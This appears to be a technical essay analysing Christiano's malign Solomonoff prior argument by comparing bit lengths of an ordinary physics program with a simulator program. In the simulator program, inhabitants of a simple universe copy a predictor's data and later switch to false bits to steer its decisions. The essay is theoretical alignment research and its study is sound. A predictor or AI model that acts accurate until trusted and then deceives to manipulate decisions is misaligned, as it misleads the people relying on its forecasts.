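# The description length of a simulator hypothesis: a simple universe with a designated output channel

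## The universal prior and the two programs being compared

The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, is a probability distribution over strings of bits. It gives a string high probability if a short computer program prints it. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1964 as a general method of prediction, and Leonid Levin made it mathematically rigorous in 1970 and 1971 (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*). Someone who predicts with it needs no theory of the data beforehand. Every computer program counts as a hypothesis about where the data come from, and the program's length determines the hypothesis's initial weight.

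In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this method has a weakness. Some short programs run a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants could work out that somebody elsewhere predicts with the universal prior, arrange for their universe to output the same bits that this predictor has been observing, and change the bits later, when a decision they care about depends on the prediction. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on LessWrong, the forum where most of the debate took place, credits the argument to Christiano and lists the essays that grew out of it. One of these, Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), explains the argument and the main objections. Much of the dispute is about whether a program of this sort is shorter or longer than one that runs the predictor's true physics and reads the data out of it.

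### A prior over random programs

To define the prior, first fix a universal machine U, which is to say a programming language in which one can write any program at all. The machine reads its program one bit at a time and writes output bits as it goes, never erasing any. Now choose the program by tossing a fair coin for every bit. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular program of n bits is 2^−n. The universal prior of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

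> M(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p) over all programs p that make U print a string beginning with x

(The sum skips any program that only adds bits to the end of a shorter one already included.) Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* builds the whole theory from this picture, in which coin flips determine the code and the code determines the data. If coin flips determined the data directly, past data would carry no information for predicting future data. Random code makes prediction possible because a short loop that prints a regular pattern has a fair chance of turning up by accident.

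A predictor can then use the prior to predict the next bit. In Xu's example, the predictor has seen 0101. The predictor looks up the priors of 01010 and 01011 and rescales them to add to one, which gives the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1.

Sterkenburg proves that no algorithm can compute the universal prior's predictions exactly. He also proves that an algorithm can at best converge on them eventually, with no guarantee that a longer calculation comes closer than a shorter one. Christiano's argument is therefore about a mathematical object, and about predictors who approximate it or reason about it in the abstract.

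### Turning bits into odds

Each additional bit of length halves a program's prior weight. A program 10 bits shorter than another therefore has 2^10 = 1,024 times its prior weight. A 20-bit difference gives the shorter program odds of about a million to one, and a 30-bit difference gives it odds of about a billion to one.

Data change these odds only when the two programs disagree. After every observed bit, the predictor multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that bit. A program that prints definite bits keeps its weight as long as it is right and drops to zero at its first mistake. If the true physics involves chance, the program describing it gives probabilities instead and loses some weight at every step, but a rival that gives the observed bits the same probabilities loses just as much. Two programs that have made the same million correct predictions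 therefore still have their starting odds.

Suppose that only two programs are left, that the manipulated one is 10 bits shorter, and that it now prints a false bit. The predictor gives the true bit a probability of about 1 in 1,025. The true bit then rules out the manipulated program, but the predictor has already acted on the forecast. The standard guarantee for universal prediction allows this. In the general form Sterkenburg states, the total loss of a mixture of hypotheses never exceeds that of any single member by more than the negative logarithm of that member's starting weight, where the loss on each bit is the negative logarithm of the probability given to it. For a member program of L bits, the extra loss is at most L bits over the whole future. The false forecast adds about 10 bits of loss. If the true program is thousands of bits long, the guarantee allows many such mistakes,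 and it does not limit the harm that acting on any one of them could do.

Once the shorter program has a large lead, a few more bits barely change the weights. With two programs, a 3-bit lead gives the shorter one about 89 percent of the weight, a 9-bit lead gives it 99.8 percent, and a 10-bit lead gives it 99.9 percent. An estimate of a large lead can therefore be off by dozens of bits without much effect, but when the lead is near zero, an error of a few bits can change which program gets most of the weight.

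Weight also adds up across programs. Together, 1,024 programs of equal length that all print the same data weigh as much as one program 10 bits shorter. Lang points out that a hypothesis can get a great deal of weight this way, from many longish descriptions, without having a short one. So "length" in what follows is a slight simplification. When a family of programs does the same job, we compare using the length of a single program with the family's combined weight.

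### Lengths depend on the machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Xu illustrates this with a made-up variant of Python in which the programmer must type every letter of a command ten times in a row, because the interpreter deletes all the others. Writing a long program this way would be very wasteful. But Python has a command, exec, that runs any text as ordinary Python, so the programmer can type those four letters ten times each and write the rest normally. The variant then adds only a few dozen characters, however long the program is.

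This is an instance of the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other with an interpreter, so the shortest programs for a string on two machines differ in length by at most the size of the interpreter, whatever the string. Sterkenburg shows that the theorem gives little reason to ignore the choice of machine, though people often cite it for that purpose. For two fixed machines, the program lengths per bit of data converge as the string grows without limit, but when the string is fixed first, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference between the two lengths any size.

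The choice of language matters when comparing simulators with true physics, because the data are finite and a gap of 20 or 30 bits would settle the comparison. Xu reports that programs for the same simple universe run from 6 to 96 bytes depending on the language, a spread of 720 bits. We can therefore say which program is shorter only after specifying the machine, and a machine with a built-in instruction for either universe would bias the result. We can hope for an answer that holds for most machines a predictor would plausibly pick without either universe in mind.

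Xu also concludes from the tenfold Python example that the shortest way to do a task in a given language may be an indirect route through something else, which loses any safety features the original language had. A simple universe with clever inhabitants could be such a route.

### Running time is free

The prior depends on a program's length in bits, not on how long the program runs. A loop that repeats 10^100 times takes only a few symbols to write, while a loop that repeats some irregular 40-digit number of times needs about 133 bits for the number alone. The first loop runs far longer, but the prior gives it more weight because its program is shorter. Xu calls this notion of simplicity unintuitive.

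The universal prior does not penalize either program for its running time, and Christiano's argument relies heavily on this. The program in his argument has to run a universe until life appears, until the descendants of that life understand their own physics, and then for as long as they need to study other universes by simulation. None of this running time adds to the program's length. Some priors do penalize running time. The speed prior, which Xu discusses, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, so a run of 10^100 steps would add 332 bits.

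### The camera data and the ordinary program

In Christiano's recurring example, someone in 2020 builds a camera for an AI system, records the bits the camera outputs, and uses the universal prior to predict the next ones. Economically significant decisions depend on the predictions. These bits are the camera data, and the person or machine predicting them is the predictor.

The ordinary program is the hypothesis intended to win. It contains the physical laws and initial conditions of the predictor's universe, along with a reading rule that turns the running universe into a string of output bits. The reading rule has two parts. A pointer specifies where and when to read, and a decoding rule specifies which physical states count as 0 and which as 1.

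The program needs a reading rule in addition to the laws and initial conditions of the universe, because it has to print a particular string of bits, the output of this camera and no other. The rule is easy to forget because nobody writes it down in ordinary science, where a physicist who has the laws and the initial conditions would say that the theory is complete. Lang makes the same point in answer to a question about observers who see only a small part of the world, saying that the hypothesis must then describe both the universe and the observer's location in time and space.

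Simulating less could shorten the pointer. Xu compares several programs that predict what a certain person will type next. One simulates the person and the immediate surroundings, another the whole Earth, and another the universe from its beginning. The local simulation hardly needs a pointer, since it is built around the person, but its initial conditions are a full description of a human being and a room. The universe has much simpler initial conditions, and Xu thinks simulating it may well give the shortest program of the three, even though picking out the typing is then "likely to be a very complicated procedure". The ordinary program for the camera data also simulates the universe from its beginning.

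The universal prior has no built-in preference for programs whose universe contains the predictor, so the ordinary program gets no credit for describing the predictor's own universe. Cole Wyeth (2025) stresses this in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, since any physical predictor knows that it is part of the universe it makes predictions about. Wyeth came to take Christiano's argument more seriously for this reason, but still has many reservations about whether it works.

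### The simulator program

The rival program, the simulator program, has the same structure. It contains the laws of some simpler physics, initial conditions for that physics, and a rule for reading bits from some physical feature of that universe, called the output channel. In the argument, the universe's inhabitants, the simulators, have learned to control this channel.

The universal prior is a sum over the outputs of all programs, and one of those programs runs the simulators' universe. By acting on the output channel, the simulators change that program's output, and so change a number the predictor uses, without any signal passing between the two universes. The blog post *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) describes the nesting this requires. An outer program runs a universe containing reasoning beings, who simulate a second universe. In that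 second universe, a procedure resembling the universal prior weighs many programs against some data. The beings copy those data onto a channel in their own universe, and if the outer program happens to read from that channel, it prints the predictor's data.

Much of this chain might not happen. Life might never arise, or its descendants might have no interest in other people's predictions, or they might send some other predictor's data. Each thing the inhabitants must do, but do only with probability p, effectively adds −log₂(p) bits to the simulator program. This is because a universe with chance in it draws on random bits, which count as part of the program. If the inhabitants do the required thing in a fraction p of the possible continuations, those continuations hold a fraction p of the weight, which is equivalent to making the program −log₂(p) bits longer. Christiano gives the example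 of a strategy that a civilisation adopts with probability 1 in 1,000, which adds about 10 bits.

If the program specifies every detail of the initial conditions and the laws are deterministic, the inhabitants either influence the output channel or they don't, and p expresses only the ignorance of whoever is doing the calculation. The average weight is still p times the full weight. But for a single universe, that average represents a 999 in 1,000 chance of no influence and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the full amount. The 10-bit penalty is a fair description only if there are many comparable universes and the inhabitants of some of them succeed.

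Write K(…) for the number of bits that a part of a program takes up on the chosen machine, given the parts already written. The two totals are:

> L(ordinary) = K(true physics) + K(true initial conditions) + K(reading rule for the camera)

> L(simulator) = K(simpler physics) + K(its initial conditions) + K(reading rule for the channel) − log₂(p₁) − log₂(p₂) − …

Each probability in the second line is conditional on the earlier steps, so the logarithms add. Three steps with probabilities of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/1,000 require 1, 3.3 and 10 bits, for a total of a little over 14.

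Only the difference between the totals matters:

> D = L(ordinary) − L(simulator), and the odds in favour of the simulator program are 2^D to 1

The prior weights of programs of 5,000 and 4,990 bits have the same ratio as those of programs of 200 and 190 bits. Whatever both programs need, such as the code for stepping a universe forward in time, cancels. Showing that some part of the simulator program is long therefore doesn't refute the argument if the corresponding part of the ordinary program is just as long. Xu uses this reply against the objection that simulators would struggle to control any channel that is simple to locate. The channel only has to be simple compared with the channels of other programs that predict equally well, and a camera on Earth isn't simple to locate either.

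### Does manipulation need extra code?

Many people who first meet the argument think they can dismiss it without counting anything. One commenter put the objection to Christiano in 2018 by comparing two programs. A manipulative program must print, say, a million correct bits about our world before it switches to manipulation, while a second program prints the same bits and then continues correctly. Both need enough information about our world to get the million bits right, but the manipulative program must also contain the manipulation. The commenter concluded that the second program is shorter and so outweighs the first. Xu records the same objection under the name "Malign implies complex".

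Christiano first replied that a short program can run a much longer one as a subroutine. The commenter took this to mean a short program that generates a long one, runs it, and then passes the output through a third piece of code that manipulates it. The commenter objected that removing the third piece would leave an even shorter program that doesn't manipulate the output. Christiano had not meant a program of that kind. He compared the case to simulating the universe, which involves simulating the Earth in 1997, yet nobody would conclude that the shortest program for the universe must be longer than the shortest program for the Earth in 1997. The commenter then explained the objection in terms of the million correct bits.

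Christiano next replied by describing the simulator program. It runs a certain simple cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all follow one fixed rule) and outputs the value at location X once every T steps, starting from step T0. The program needs to specify only the automaton's rule, its starting state and the numbers X, T and T0. It has no line about our world or about switching to deception, so there is no manipulating piece to delete. The living things in the grid, their science, their interest in a distant predictor and their plan to be accurate first and deceptive later all come from running the program. The ordinary program likewise has no line about Earth or about the engineer who built the camera. The commenter then reread Christiano's post and reported no longer seeing any obvious holes in it.

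Xu's counter-argument is essentially the same. The simulators have their own reasons to predict well and then stop, and since nobody coded this strategy into the program, it adds nothing to the program's length. This argument can be taken further, because an honest predictor in this family of programs would need extra code. A programmer would have to add to Christiano's automaton, for instance, a rule for finding the simulators' computers and reading their true forecast of the camera instead of the message they chose to send.

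The reply refutes the argument that the ordinary program must always be shorter, but it doesn't show that the simulator program is shorter. Comparing them still requires putting numbers into the two formulas. The objection is still right that the information singling out this particular camera must be counted somewhere. The ordinary program's pointer contains it, while for the simulator program it is counted in one of the probabilities. If the simulators were equally likely to copy any of a million data streams, only a millionth of the program's weight would go to the camera data, which would add about 20 bits to the total.

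## The cost of a simple universe

The simulator program begins with the laws and initial conditions of a universe with simpler physics. Christiano expected both to be very short. In 2016 he guessed that a Turing machine with only 2 to 4 states could probably implement a rich physical universe hospitable to life, and that cellular automata and other simple models of computation contain such universes with similarly short descriptions.

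A Turing machine has a head that moves along an endless tape of cells and rewrites one cell at a time. At each step, a fixed table determines the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. If we treat the machine as a universe, the table is its physics and the tape's starting contents are its initial conditions.

### The price of a table

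A machine with n states and two symbols has a table of 2n entries. Each entry picks one of 2 symbols, 2 directions and n next states, so it has 4n options, and

> K(laws) ≈ 2n · log₂(4n) bits

A machine with two states takes 12 bits to specify, and one with four states takes 32. As a check, Wolfram Science's *Universality in Turing Machines and Other Systems* gives 4,096 machines with two states and two colours, which is 2^12. About five years after the original post, in an exchange with the critic Michael Cohen, Christiano told a story about a civilisation that discovers that its physics is a 22-state Turing machine. The same formula gives 284 bits for that machine. Christiano chose the number to make the story vivid and warned that it wasn't realistic, so the number shouldn't count as a revised estimate.

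Other conventions change the totals. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, also let a table entry stop the machine, which adds less than one bit in each of these cases. They point out that renaming the states, apart from the starting one, changes the table but not the behaviour. Each machine with n states has (n − 1)! such copies. Adding their weights saves 2.6 bits for four states and 65 bits for 22 states, which reduces the 22-state total from 284 bits to about 219.

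But the program has to state how many states it has, which takes a few more bits. Unless the predictor's universal machine reads such tables directly, the program also needs an interpreter for them, which could easily be longer than a 32-bit table. Christiano did say that the exact number depends on the model of computation.

### From universal computation to agents

The formula gives the length of a table whether or not anything could live in the universe it describes. That universe must at least allow computing, because the simulators need machines large enough to run other civilisations. A Turing machine is universal if it can carry out any computation, given the right program on its tape. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) surveys the smallest such machines found so far. With s symbols instead of two, the table for a machine with n states takes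 ns · log₂(2ns) bits, which depends only on the product ns.

| States | Symbols | Bits for the table | Can it compute anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12 | no |
| 3 | 2 | 22 | no |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | unknown |
| 2 | 4 | 32 | yes, on a repeating background |
| 6 | 2 | 55 | yes, on a repeating background |
| 6 | 4 | 134 | yes, on a blank background |
| 15 | 2 | 177 | yes, on a blank background |
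| 22 | 2 | 284 | yes, on a blank background |

Christiano's lowest figure therefore looks too low for a universe with computers in it if the machine has two symbols. But Christiano didn't fix the number of symbols, and with four symbols, two states are enough if a suitable pattern fills the rest of the tape. Also, the proofs behind the two "no" entries cover only machines that halt when they finish. Neary and Woods noted in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) that nobody knows whether these proofs extend to machines with a repeating background.

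That background is part of the initial conditions. The 32-bit machine simulates Rule 110, which acts on a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. Each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, and the rule needs one bit for each, so 8 bits specify Rule 110 within its family. But the proof that Rule 110 is universal also uses one fixed string that repeats forever to the left of the input and another that repeats forever to the right. A program that uses this construction has to contain both strings.

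In *simple turing machines universality encodings etc*, Wolfram (2007) asked what a starting tape may contain if setting it up can't require a universal computer. Wolfram saw nothing especially natural about an endless row of 0s. The universal prior doesn't need such a restriction. It allows any starting tape and adds the length of the shortest program that writes it to the description length.

On a universal machine, some starting tape leads to agents, because the tape could contain a program that simulates a hospitable world. But that program may be long, and a universal machine started on a blank tape may do nothing interesting. Whether a universe with agents can have a short description therefore depends on what its laws produce without such a program.

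The Busy Beaver problem gives some evidence here. The problem is to find how long a machine of a given size can run from a blank tape before halting. Blanchard and colleagues solved it for two-symbol machines with five states by determining whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. They estimate that about 80 percent end up repeating one pattern while drifting along the tape. Others count in binary or in Fibonacci numbers, or draw fractals. One behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it falls into a loop, but none of these behaviors resembles an ecosystem.

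Still, the list omits machines with no halting entry in their tables, because these obviously never halt, and a universe that is supposed to run indefinitely could well be one of them. It is also unknown whether a universal five-state machine exists. Settling the six-state case, at 55 bits, means solving a problem that resembles the notoriously hard Collatz conjecture, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. So a few dozen bits of law can produce behaviour that even mathematicians find very hard to predict. It is a guess that laws this short can also produce organisms that reproduce, vary and eventually do physics.

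The guess is less plausible if the physics that supports life has to be reversible, meaning that each state has only one possible predecessor. *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (2026) proves that no reversible machine with one or two states is universal, and the smallest known three-state universal one uses 600 symbols. But nobody has shown that life needs reversible laws.

### Xu's price for the Game of Life

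Xu estimated the description length of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three survives, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Life is a better candidate than most small Turing machines because it has two dimensions of space and, according to Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life*, can simulate any Turing machine and a universal constructor, a machine that builds other machines.

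*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* estimates about 4 bytes for the rule, 8 for the starting pattern and at most 2 for sampling a cell at intervals. Xu rounds the total of 14 bytes to "maybe 16", or 128 bits, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits. The rule and the starting pattern account for 96 of the 128 bits.

The 4-byte figure comes from code golf, in which programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task. Xu's range of 6 to 96 bytes comes from golfed versions of Life. Xu takes the shortest, and a friend who wrote the 96-byte version judged that the 6 bytes contain only about 4 bytes of information. Xu uses the minimum because simulators can concentrate on predictors whose language happens to make the simulators' universe short to describe. This reasoning depends on which predictors the simulators target, since the 6-byte program isn't available for a predictor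 who has already fixed some other language.

LifeWiki's *Conway's Game of Life* gives the rule as B3/S23: birth with three live neighbours, survival with two or three. Specifying a rule of this type takes 18 bits, one for each neighbour count from 0 to 8, for dead cells and again for live ones. A 32-bit total leaves 14 bits for the grid, the counting of neighbours, the simultaneous update of all cells and the instruction to run forever. A program can be that short only if the language already contains most of these things.

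Other golfed versions are consistent with this. Dyalog, which makes a version of the programming language APL, publishes a one-line Life function of fewer than 40 characters. It uses built-in operations that shift whole arrays and combine them in every pairing, and its world wraps around at the edges. In GolfScript, a language designed for short programs, code.golf's *Game of Life in GolfScript in Bytes* shows that one player shortened a solution from 112 bytes to 71, or 568 bits. *Golfing the Game of Life (and its variations)* (xem, 2016) reports versions of the bare algorithm from an earlier contest, the shortest of which took 126 bytes.

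Binary lambda calculus, at the other extreme, has only functions and their application, with no built-in numbers, lists or grids. Its programs are strings of bits, and a Life program would have to construct all of these features itself. Several hundred bits seems a reasonable guess for its length. For comparison, a lookup table for a cell and its eight neighbours has 2^9 = 512 one-bit entries, so a program that stored the rule this way instead of counting live neighbours would use 512 bits on the table alone.

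The bits missing from the 6-byte program are therefore in the language's interpreter. How much this weakens Xu's estimate depends on the ordinary program, which also needs numbers, loops and some representation of space. The code that both programs need cancels when their lengths are compared. So 4 bytes is too low for a Life program in a minimal language, but it could be about right for the code Life needs beyond what any physics would need.

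### Hand-picked and random starts

Xu next counts the bits for the starting pattern. An 8-by-8 square of cells takes 64 bits to write out, and Xu thinks some pattern of that size would give rise to intelligent life, but adds "I'm not an expert". For comparison, Life has a pattern of 10 live cells that grows forever, and HighLife, a variant with a slightly different rule, has one of 12 live cells that copies itself. Choosing 10 cells in an 8-by-8 square takes 37 bits and choosing 12 takes 42, so indefinite growth and self-copying both take few bits to specify. But evolution also needs copies that differ, survive with their differences and pass them on, and neither pattern has been enough to show that.

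There are 2^64 patterns in the square, about 18 quintillion. If a random one had better than a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of leading to intelligent life, we should expect at least one to do so, and 64 bits would be enough. If the chance is smaller, the program probably needs a larger square. Nobody has an estimate of this chance, because a computer can run only a small sample of the patterns for a limited time, and evolution might need more space and steps than anyone could ever simulate.

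The 64 bits may also be an overestimate. The weights of all the working patterns add up, so if a fraction f of patterns lead to suitable inhabitants, specifying the starting pattern effectively takes −log₂(f) bits, whatever the size of the square. If one pattern in a thousand works, it takes about 10 bits instead of 64. It takes the full 64 bits only when a single pattern works.

The same reasoning applies to a starting state that fills a large region at random. Specifying one filling of a 1,000-by-1,000 square takes a million bits, but if half of all fillings lead to a civilisation, the programs for all the fillings together lose only one bit of weight at this step. If the output depends on the exact filling, the million bits must be counted again. Civilisations that grew from different starts count together only if they send the same data through the same channel, and any disagreement among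 them lowers the probabilities in the later terms.

A third option is to let a short routine generate an endless pattern that looks random. The routine adds perhaps some dozens of bits to the program, and every small pattern should turn up somewhere on the grid. Intelligent life then needs only some positive chance of appearing in each region, however tiny. This is close to what Christiano had in mind, which was to run a huge universe for a very long time and let life appear somewhere and spread until it controls most of what there is. Running time doesn't count toward description length, so the wait adds no bits. But life appears at an unpredictable place, in a universe full of other debris. If it can spread through the debris, a program can read at almost any location, as long as it reads late enough. Otherwise the program must specify where life is, and the pointer to that location takes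 up the bits saved on the starting state.

A shorter law can also require a rarer start. A 40-bit law under which one start in 2^100 succeeds takes 140 bits in effect, more than a 100-bit law under which most starts succeed. The simplest universe is therefore the one that minimizes the length of the law plus the bits needed to specify a successful start, and it may not have the shortest law that permits life.

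### When simpler physics saves anything

For laws and initial conditions, the difference between the two programs is

> saving = K(true physics) + K(true initial conditions) − K(simpler physics) − K(its initial conditions)

Xu instead compares the 10 to 1,000 bytes with the observations a predictor will have made before an important decision, which Xu puts at a megabyte or more. The description of the simulators' universe is very short by that standard, but a description of the true laws of physics probably would be too, so we can't tell from this comparison which set of laws is shorter.

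Nobody knows the length of the true laws. The standard model of particle physics contains about 19 constants that physicists can measure but not derive. At 20 bits each, or roughly six significant digits, they would take 380 bits, not counting the equations. If the true laws and initial conditions took 500 bits, and Xu's figure of 96 bits for Life were right, the simulator program would start with a 404-bit advantage. But a deeper theory might produce the constants from a short formula. Christiano thinks our physics is probably simple, in which case that advantage could be small.

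It can't be negative, though, provided we compare the ordinary program with simulators in whichever universe has the shortest description. Our universe contains agents, so the length of its laws and initial conditions is an upper limit on the minimum description length of a universe with agents, and the only such limit based on observation. The 8,000 bits at the top of Xu's range would matter only if the true physics took at least that many bits to describe, because otherwise simulators under the true laws would have a shorter description.

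The argument therefore depends less on Christiano's 2 to 4 states than it first appears. If every simpler universe is barren, both programs use the same laws and initial conditions, so these terms cancel. The simulator program can then be shorter only if its reading rule saves more bits than it takes to specify the simulators' choices.

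## The cost of saying where and when to read

A reading rule starts with a pointer to a place and a time. In the simulator program, this pointer can take a few bits or several hundred, depending on whether the place and the starting step have short descriptions.

### Addresses and descriptions

Take a cellular automaton with 10^60 cells that runs for 10^40 steps. The program can number the cells and state the number of the one it reads. If that number has to be able to name any cell, it takes

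> log₂(10^60) ≈ 199 bits

and the number of the starting step takes another log₂(10^40) ≈ 133. An arbitrary cell at an arbitrary moment therefore takes about 332 bits. That is more than three times the 96 bits that *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* allows for the rule and starting pattern of the Game of Life.

Suppose the automaton starts with a single non-zero cell. The program had to write that cell before the first step, so it already stores the position, and specifying "the cell that was first non-zero" adds only a few bits. In general, the pointer is as long as the shortest description of the place and time, given the rest of the program. The logarithm is roughly an upper limit, because the program can always give the address explicitly.

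Most places have no description much shorter than their address. There are about 2^332 combinations of cell and step but fewer than 2^302 descriptions of under 302 bits, so fewer than one combination in a billion has a description more than 30 bits shorter than its address. A place chosen for some unrelated reason is very unlikely to be one of these, but simulators can deliberately look for one.

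An infinite grid has too many cells for all its addresses to have the same length. The cells' weights must add up to no more than one, so they must shrink towards zero far from wherever the program starts counting. In two dimensions, a cell at distance r takes about 2·log₂(2r) bits, plus a few to mark where the address ends. That is about 22 bits at a distance of a thousand cells and 201 bits at a distance of 10^30. Christiano concludes that if the starting state fills a tiny region and leaves the rest blank, programs that read from that region get more of the prior's weight than programs that read from a distant one. Xu likewise imagines an inhabitant of the Game of Life who decides to take control of the area around the cells that were alive at the start.

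### Places that stand out

Some pointers contain no coordinates. One of Xu's examples is a program that outputs whether the total number of live cells is odd or even. This would be a bad channel for simulators. A single stray cell anywhere flips the output, so they would have to control or predict the whole universe.

Christiano suggests reading from the highest-energy events in the universe. Simulators could then run an experiment at higher energies than anything in nature and encode their data in it. Another suggestion is to output the string that some recording procedure picks up most often, which simulators could influence by making many copies of a string they chose.

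Both rules replace the address with a search, and the code for the search adds to the program's length. The program must go through all events, measure each one and keep track of the best so far. The measurement may take little code if the laws already contain a quantity like energy, but the Game of Life has no obvious equivalent.

The search also has to end. The universal machine can't erase output, and a program can't determine partway through its simulation whether a more energetic event is still to come. It can stop at a fixed step, whose number the pointer must then include, or it can print a bit whenever an event breaks the record. The second rule also counts records set before life existed. In a universe like ours, which was hottest at the beginning, early natural events may set records that no civilisation can beat.

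A first-occurrence pointer avoids this problem. The program starts reading at the place and time where some condition is first met, so one description replaces both numbers in the toy case. Simulators can use this pointer only if they can bring about the condition and nature doesn't. Christiano's story about a civilisation that tries to influence the prior includes such a condition, a simple start sequence that would never have appeared in history.

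A good marker is large, so that it is unlikely to appear by accident, and regular, so that it takes few bits to describe. Suppose the toy automaton's debris were random, with each cell equally likely to be alive or dead. Almost any pattern of 300 cells would then turn up by accident somewhere among the 2^332 combinations of cell and step. A row of 1,000 live cells has a chance of only 2^−1000 at each place and time, or about 1 in 10^201 over the whole history, yet describing it takes perhaps 10 bits for the number 1,000 plus some code for counting along a row.

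Nature also produces large regular things, such as crystals, and the debris of a real automaton isn't random. So the simulators would have to know their universe's history well enough to find a simple pattern that is missing from it. The shorter a pattern's description, the more likely it is that something has already produced the pattern.

### Many copies of the same data

Simulators can also shorten the effective pointer by writing the same data in many places. Suppose they use m cells out of N. Then m programs print the data, one for each address. Their weights add up, so together they count as a single program with an address of

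> log₂(N) − log₂(m) = log₂(N/m) bits

A million copies shorten the address by 20 bits, from 199 to 179 in the toy case. A quadrillion cameras, one of the options in Christiano's story, would shorten it by 50 bits. To get the address down to 10 bits, the simulators would need copies in about one cell in every thousand, or 10^57 cells.

Copying seems to gain little in these examples only because N is fixed and m is small. The effective length of the address depends on the fraction m/N, so multiplying both the number of cells and the number of copies by a thousand leaves it unchanged. A civilisation that has spread through most of its universe and gives one part in a million of it to the channel has an address of about 20 bits, however large that universe is.

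A rule could number only structures of a certain kind instead of cells, and then the relevant fraction is the share of those structures that carry the data. Christiano uses this to compare a camera on early Earth with channels that our distant descendants could build in the same universe. The camera has an advantage because it comes early, when less is going on, so a rule that looks for an interesting structure has fewer to choose from. Christiano thinks this effect is small.

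The cost of saying where and when to read would be large for a single channel. If the later universe contains 10^30 times as many interesting structures as early Earth, picking out one of them takes 100 more bits. But if the descendants put their data into one structure in a million, picking out a structure with the data takes 20 bits in total, however many structures there are. Copies also help the ordinary program, though probably not much. If eight files hold the camera data and the same rule can read any of them, the program is 3 bits shorter.

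### Starting late enough

The simulators can't control anything before they exist. If a program starts printing bits from their channel before then, each of those early bits has to match the predictor's data by luck, which in effect adds one bit to the program's length. In a universe where life needs 10^30 steps to take control, a program that reads a cell at every step from the beginning would in effect be about 10^30 bits longer. The pointer therefore has to include a delay before reading starts.

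A long delay can have a short description. A program can specify step 2^130 of the toy automaton's 10^40 steps by giving the exponent and an instruction to raise 2 to that power. The exponent takes 8 bits. With the instruction and a few bits to mark where the exponent ends, the total is perhaps 20 bits, compared with 133 for an arbitrary step.

A program can specify much larger numbers by running another computation and waiting for it to halt. Xu suggests busy beaver numbers for this. The table uses running times from BusyBeaverWiki and the same formula for a machine's length as before. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 means 10^(10^10).

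| Machine | Bits for its table | Steps before it halts | Bits to write that number in binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| five states, longest-running | 43 | 47,176,870 | 26 |
| six states, found in July 2000 | 55 | over 5.36 × 10^42 | 142 |
| six states, found in June 2010 | 55 | over 7.41 × 10^36,534 | about 121,000 |
| six states, record since June 2025 | 55 | over 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 | too many to write down |

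With five states, describing the machine takes more bits than writing out its running time, which Blanchard and colleagues proved is at most 47,176,870 steps. A sixth state adds 12 bits, and the running time becomes a tower of tens whose height is a second tower, whose height is a third tower of about eight tens. According to Quanta Magazine's *Turing machines* (2025), the lower limit for six states established in 2022 already had more digits than the universe has atoms, and one contributor raised it twice in June 2025, nine days apart.

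The program needs only one six-state machine that halts late, so it doesn't matter that nobody knows the exact maximum for six states. The program also needs an interpreter for the machine's table, unless it already has one because the simulators' universe is itself a Turing machine.

So a short description can specify an enormous start time, but a start time can also be too late. If each cell in the toy automaton has two possible values, the whole grid has 2^(10^60) possible states, and with fixed laws it must start repeating itself within that many steps. The record six-state machine runs for much longer than that, so by the time it halts, the toy universe has spent almost its entire history repeating the same cycle of states. An infinite grid doesn't have to repeat, but the simulators would still have to survive and keep control of the channel until the start time.

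One obstacle to manipulation that *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* lists is that pointers to very late times may be too complicated, so intelligent life would probably have to evolve relatively quickly. Wyeth credits this point to Abram Demski, a researcher who discussed the argument with Wyeth, and gives no figure in bits.

The figure depends on how precise the start time has to be:

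- If the simulators never lose control, any late enough step will do. The delay then takes only as many bits as the shortest program that runs for long enough before halting. As the required wait gets longer, this length grows more slowly than any unbounded function that a computer can calculate.
- If they keep control for as long as it took them to get it, the period contains a power of two, and a start time near 10^40 takes about 20 bits.
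- If they keep control for only a billionth of that time, the program also has to give about the first 30 binary digits of the start time, for a total of 50 bits.
- If only one exact step will do, and nothing about it is special, the start time takes the full 133 bits.

In the first two cases, the program must start reading at the first bit of the message, even if the simulators control the channel for much longer. If they keep repeating a million-bit message, a randomly chosen starting point lands on the first bit about once in a million tries, which adds 20 bits to the description. They can avoid most of this by starting the message at steps with short descriptions, such as powers of two.

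Demski's objection is therefore strongest when the program has to find an event whose time has no short description. Wyeth raises it for a version of the argument in which the simulators run copies of the predictor's whole world, so the pointer has to find one of the copies. The objection is much weaker when the simulators open a channel at a round-numbered time step and keep it open.

Wyeth doubts that a simple solution, such as starting to read as soon as intelligent life has appeared, can get around the delay. The program would have to contain a definition of intelligence, and with that definition it would be simpler to find the predictor in the predictor's own universe than to go through another universe.

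A first-occurrence pointer can shorten the description of where and when to read. A program that waits for a row of 1,000 live cells contains no definition of intelligence, even if only intelligent beings would ever build such a row. The same test doesn't help the ordinary program unless somebody has built such a row next to the camera. The approach works only if some test is short to describe but still hard enough that nothing lifeless passes it first.

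### One number for the delay and the speed

Xu's sampling rule, which reads one cell "every <large number> time ticks", needs no separate start time. Suppose the simulators take control of the cell within 10^40 steps and the interval is 10^50. Only the sample at step 0 comes before they take control, so at most one bit has to be right by chance. They control every sample from step 10^50 onwards, but they have to hold the cell for 10^56 steps to output a million bits.

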